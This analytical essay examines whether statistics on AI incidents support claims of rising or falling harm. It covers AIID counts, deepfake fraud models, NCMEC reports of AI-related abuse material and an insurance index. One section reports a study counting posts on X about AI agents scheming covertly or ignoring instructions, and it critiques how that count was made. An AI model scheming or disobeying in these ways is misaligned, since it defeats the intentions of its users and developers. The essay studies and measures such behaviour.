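### The AI Index: from 233 to 362

According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If incidents occur independently, the 95% range for the rise is about 32% to 83%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

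The figure of 233 incidents for 2024 is probably out of date, because Stanford HAI published the same number a year earlier, before many late reports for 2024 could arrive. If those reports have since added 129 incidents, the 2024 total now equals the 362 that the AI Index gives for 2025. The 2026 edition also describes the 362 as incidents "reported" in 2025, so it is unclear whether a harm from 2024 that surfaced in 2025 is counted under 2024 or 2025.

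A fresh download sorted by date of harm would settle both questions. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached incident 1,697 by September 2026, but incident numbers can't replace those dates because they don't give the year of the harm.

Even if the 55% rise remains after the recount, an increase in the share of incidents reported from 5% to 7.8% would explain all of it. Larger changes have occurred elsewhere. The share of harmful events that US hospitals captured went from 14% to 35% in ten years, and publicity seems to have raised vaccine reports by more than 55%. The table shows what the 55% rise would mean for the incident rate under different assumptions.

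| Growth in exposure | Reported share falls 25% | Share unchanged | Share rises 25% | Share rises 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +107% | +55% | +24% | 0% |
| Doubles | +4% | −22% | −38% | −50% |
| Triples | −31% | −48% | −59% | −67% |

If AI use doubled and the database kept recording the same share of incidents, the incident rate fell by 22%. The rate rose only if AI use grew by less than 55% or the database recorded a smaller share of incidents.

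Checking what counts as an incident requires reading the entries. In incident 1,697, a police officer used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. One editor might classify this as an AI incident, while another might consider it a conventional abuse of a police database. If editors became more willing to accept such cases during 2025, the count would rise even if harm did not change. The AI Index gives only totals, so comparing deaths or serious injuries also requires the individual records.

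In the same series, the AIID's intake dropped in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to limited data collection. A chart that starts in 2022 therefore exaggerates the growth since then. Nobody has published a similar account of 2025. The database's editors are the people to ask, because they know how many hours they and their contributors worked each year.

Stanford HAI supports its claim with a second source, OECD AIM, which peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. A peak month is a poor guide to a trend. The six-month moving average was 326, and if it covers August to January, the other five months averaged about 304. OECD AIM also changed its method in November 2024, and it draws on much the same news as the AIID's contributors, so their agreement adds little evidence.

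OECD AIM's data allows a comparison between incidents and the volume of AI news. It processes roughly 1,000 AI-related news events a day, so 326 incidents a month is about 1% of the month's events. If incidents rise while that percentage stays level, AI news as a whole has grown just as fast.

A survey that doesn't depend on news coverage shows a different pattern. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents at their organisations, and the share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Incidents may have become more frequent where they were already happening, without spreading to more organisations. However, the frequency figures come from the small part of the sample that reported incidents, and business leaders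 may not know about every incident.

Total harm from AI probably rose in 2025 because people used AI so much more. The figures of 233 and 362 are poor evidence of how much it rose, and they are compatible with a falling rate of harm per use.

### Deepfake fraud and the study that was a blog post

In early 2026 the AIID's blog published a roundup of three months of recent incidents, which claimed that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". As Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* soon reported on the post under a headline that called it a "study" that had found deepfake fraud on "an industrial scale". The roundup could show that editors had found plenty of examples, but not how much fraud there was or whether it was growing.

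Abraham and colleagues' own analysis is more systematic. It covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, including many unrelated to fraud. The AIID recorded an average of 6.7 deepfake incidents a month from January 2023 to January 2025 and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025. If the share of incidents that were reported had doubled, that alone would be enough to explain the increase.

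To separate harm from exposure and attention, the researchers fitted a model in which the expected monthly count depends on three things:

- **Exposure:** the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the software site GitHub had given eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less.
- **Attention:** worldwide Google searches for "deepfake".
- **Time:** a curve that can bend upwards or downwards.

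They then looked at the gap between the actual count and the model's prediction, which they call excess risk. It jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. From February 2025 it was back near its long-run average, even though the raw count was at its highest. They interpret this as a return to the baseline rate of incidents per unit of tool availability, but do not say whether deepfakes had become less risky or the measure of exposure had grown faster than the incidents.

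The formula doesn't support even that cautious reading, because the prediction already includes the time curve. A gap near the average means only that incidents were growing about as fast as the curve. The curve bends upwards, with borderline significance (p = 0.055). Because the model already adjusts for exposure, an upward bend suggests that incidents per unit of exposure were accelerating. The analysis therefore provides no evidence that deepfake risk fell in 2025.

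The date of the jump is uncertain too. The database recorded only about six deepfake incidents in the 20 months before March 2022, and the break came as early as September 2021 in the researchers' checks on their exposure measure. GitHub stars are also a doubtful measure of exposure, because they reflect interest among programmers and miss people who make deepfakes with commercial apps.

### Why adjusting for attention can remove real harm

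In the deepfake model, a month with one standard deviation more searches (about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale) has 1.88 times as many expected incidents. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that attention affects how many incidents people discover. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data fit anything from a slight decrease to a fourfold increase.

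Even a precise estimate would not show the direction of cause. Attention can lead to more reports, but harm also leads to attention. Abraham and colleagues mention the deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024, a harm that caused a huge worldwide spike in searches.

Suppose that attention has no effect on reporting, that deepfake fraud doubles in a year, and that worry about it raises searches for the term by one standard deviation. Recorded incidents double. To adjust for attention, the model divides that doubling by 1.88, which leaves growth of only 6% (2 ÷ 1.88 = 1.06) and removes nearly all of a real increase.

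Leaving attention out has the opposite risk, because a media craze then counts as harm. Analysts can limit both errors:

- **Use attention that the harm could not have caused.** Searches for new AI products are a better choice than searches for "deepfake", because fraud has little influence on them.
- **Look for interruptions.** When an election or a war pushes AI out of the news for a few weeks, the drop in recorded incidents gives some idea of how much coverage alone matters.
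- **Publish the trend with and without the adjustment.** If attention does increase reporting and harm does increase attention, the unadjusted figure is probably too high and the adjusted one too low.

### Reports of AI-related child abuse material

Online companies that find suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, then rose 22-fold to 1.5 million in 2025.

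One company's detection system accounts for most of the rise. Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC confirms that they concerned possible abuse material in datasets used to train AI. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying that it set up this reporting channel in 2024, so the rise followed the introduction of a new detection source. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, calling the volume "an outlier".

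In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explains that 380,000 of these reports came from Amazon's automatic scans for copies of known abuse images. Amazon said that none of them involved AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the reports were irrelevant to the headline. Many of Amazon's matches were also false, because it had deliberately set a low matching threshold.

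The misunderstanding lasted six months because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". A company may tick it for an AI-generated image, an old photograph in a training set, or a text prompt from a user. NCMEC also changed the form in October 2023, adding a way to flag individual files as AI-generated, so the 2023 and 2024 totals come from slightly different procedures.

Without Amazon's reports, the rise is smaller but still steep, somewhere between fivefold and elevenfold. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the 2025 total of 1.5 million leaves about 400,000, while the categories NCMEC lists add up to about 330,000. For 2024, between 36,000 and 67,000 reports remain, depending on how many of the 30,759 that Amazon AI Services filed that year carried the AI label.

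Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. The Amazon reports don't show one, but the full-year figures leave the question open. They imply that companies other than Amazon filed at least 225,000 AI-related reports in the second half of 2025, up from about 105,000 in the first half. More abuse, more AI users or more scanning could each explain the increase.

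NCMEC's *The work never stops* describes a "sharp rise" in AI-related reports before it separates out Amazon's share. The remaining reports include over 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, about 30,000 about attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 133,000 that lacked information on how AI was involved. NCMEC's page gives no such breakdown for 2024, so it doesn't show whether the most relevant category grew.

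The box also misses cases. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged just over 11,000. An annual count of the files staff label as AI-generated would be a better basis for a trend, as long as they review a steady share of the files NCMEC receives.

### Cases of AI scheming on social media

Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts cases that people post on the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 65 cases in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold rise. Common Dreams (2026) reported this as chatbots scheming "nearly five times as often", although the study counted cases posted on X and did not measure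 how often chatbots scheme.

The count comes from a series of filters:

1. Search terms and a requirement for a screenshot or a shared chat link produced 3.39 million posts over the five months.
2. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model scored the rest for evidence of scheming, and 895 posts scored at least 5 out of 9.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

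The study applied one procedure to the whole period, so a change of tool can't explain the rise. It also compared the rise with two measures of attention. Posts that passed the second step grew 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. Dividing the rise by these figures leaves growth of about 2.9-fold and 3.9-fold, respectively. The first division may remove too much, because a real increase in scheming would produce more posts about scheming. General complaints about AI are a better measure of attention, and the rise is still large after adjusting for them.

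Neither measure shows how much people were using AI agents. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of the cases recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work. If these developers tripled the number of tasks they gave agents over the five months, cases per task would have risen by only about 60%.

The count also depends on the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark, which allows partial evidence and fairly minor behaviour. If users began to post fuller screenshots, more cases would pass even if AI behaviour stayed the same. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more, too few for a monthly trend. The total also includes behaviour that was misaligned but not covert, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so "scheming" is too strong a word for many cases.

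Later counts look much less like a steady rise. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives June and July figures from the same think tank's monitoring project.

| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 |
| June 2026 | 158 |
| July 2026 | 306 |

The apparent trend depends on which months are compared, since cases nearly doubled from June to July after falling by about half from March to June. July's count was slightly below the level of late winter. If the project's total of 1,664 for 2026 covers January to July, the other six months averaged about 226 cases, and July was about 35% above that average. Before interpreting these changes, an analyst should also check that the project kept the study's search terms and scoring.

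OECD AIM logged the original study, with its nearly 700 cases, as one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). It logged the July figures, with over 300 cases, as another, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A think tank that publishes a count every month could therefore add to OECD AIM's total even if no additional harm occurred.

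Shaffer Shane and colleagues have shown that people post credible evidence of AI misbehaviour that news databases miss, and that they posted far more of it in early 2026 than in autumn 2025. These findings don't establish how often AI agents misbehave per task, which could be measured much better from developers' logs than from posts on X.

### An index that shows incidents falling relative to use

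By contrast, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 insurance paper, concludes that incidents fell relative to AI use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis, indexed both incidents and use to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents relative to use had fallen by about 80%.

The incident index averages four series:

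- AIID incidents that involve generative AI or the most advanced models;
- OpenAI's content moderation actions, user notices under EU law, and reports to NCMEC;
- Anthropic's account bans and reports to NCMEC;
- lawsuits over the same kinds of AI, 173 of them in three years.

The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and business spending on access to AI models, which gets double weight.

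The paper tested the result by removing one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. Most combinations share the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker support than 44 independent tests would give. The size of the fall also depends heavily on what the analyst compares.

| Incidents | Growth | Use | Growth | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, 2023 to 2025 | about 2-fold | Business spending | 25-fold | 8.7% |
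| Lawsuits, 2023 to 2025 | about 3-fold | Business spending | 25-fold | 12.1% |
| OpenAI moderation and reports, 2024 to 2025 | 5.1-fold | Daily ChatGPT messages | 5.8-fold | 87.5% |

The two steep falls come from dividing mostly consumer harms by business spending, so the exposure measure doesn't match the incidents. ChatGPT's weekly users grew roughly sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, and dividing the AIID's growth by that would give a fall of nearly two thirds instead of 91%. Only the OpenAI row uses two figures from the same company, and its ratio barely changes. However, OpenAI may have become better at catching abuse, which would hide a fall in the rate of abuse.

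Missing data make the index itself hard to trust. Several company series have no figures for 2023, the base year. The ratio rises in only one combination, which leaves out the AIID and the lawsuits. The incident index then reaches 146, which the paper attributes to these gaps. It is harder to explain why dropping the AIID alone raises the index from 3.77 to 5.94, because removing one of four positive numbers can't lift a simple average of 3.77 above 5.03. The calculation must differ from the simple average the paper describes.

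Lawsuit counts also depend on the source. The paper counts 173 lawsuits in three years from one academic database, but elsewhere cites a figure of about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% in a year.

Biases in the data could make the true fall larger or smaller than 80%. Account bans and content removals include harms that the companies prevented, and better detection adds more of them, which would make the true fall larger. Token counts would make it smaller, because they grow when models reason at greater length and when Google runs AI on ordinary searches, neither of which creates many new opportunities for harm.

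Under-reporting is the most serious problem. It would explain the whole 80% fall if the share of incidents recorded had dropped to a fifth of its former level, for example from 5% to 1%. That would be a large change in two years, but the paper says under-reporting to the AIID is probably growing. If so, part of the fall comes from reduced reporting.

In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable, and the resulting bulk deletion made up over 80% of that year's moderation actions. The paper rightly excludes this deletion. Including it would have made moderation seem to fall sharply in 2025 because of a product decision.

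The paper describes its finding as directional, not definitive, and notes that three annual figures can't establish a statistical trend. It also argues that the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Both could be true, in which case an insurer or regulator could face growing losses while the average use of AI becomes safer. Publicly visible incidents very probably grew more slowly than AI use between 2023 and 2025, but the 80% figure deserves little weight.

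### Wording a trend claim

An honest claim names the source, the unit, the period and the date of the download, and says how large a change in reporting would explain the trend. It also needs the right verb:

- **"Recorded incidents rose"** requires only a fair recount.
- **"Incidents rose"** requires a reason to think that the reported share did not rise enough to explain the increase.
- **"The incident rate rose"** requires a measure of exposure as well.
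- **"AI became more dangerous"** also requires evidence that the harms did not become milder.

The same standard applies to claims that harms are falling, except that the rival explanation is a drop in reporting. Anyone making a claim about risk per conversation should also state the denominator, because the estimated number of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm rose between 2024 and 2025 while the estimated rate fell.

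| Common claim | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| AI incidents rose 55% in 2025. | The AI Index gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. The earlier figure may be out of date, and a rise in the reported share from 5% to 7.8% would explain the whole increase. |
| A study found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. | AIID editors collected many examples of deepfake fraud from November 2025 to January 2026. They did not measure how common it was. |
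| AI-generated child abuse material rose 22-fold. | Reports to NCMEC with an AI label rose 22-fold in 2025, mostly because Amazon scanned its training data. Other AI-related reports rose between 5-fold and 11-fold, for reasons that are not yet clear. |
| Chatbots scheme five times as often as they did in October. | X users posted about five times as many credible cases of AI misbehaviour in February and March 2026 as in October and November 2025. The count was lower in June, and nobody has divided it by the use of AI agents. |
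| AI incidents fell 80% relative to use. | Publicly visible AI incidents grew more slowly than AI use between 2023 and 2025. Under-reporting may account for part of the gap, and its size depends on the measure of use. |
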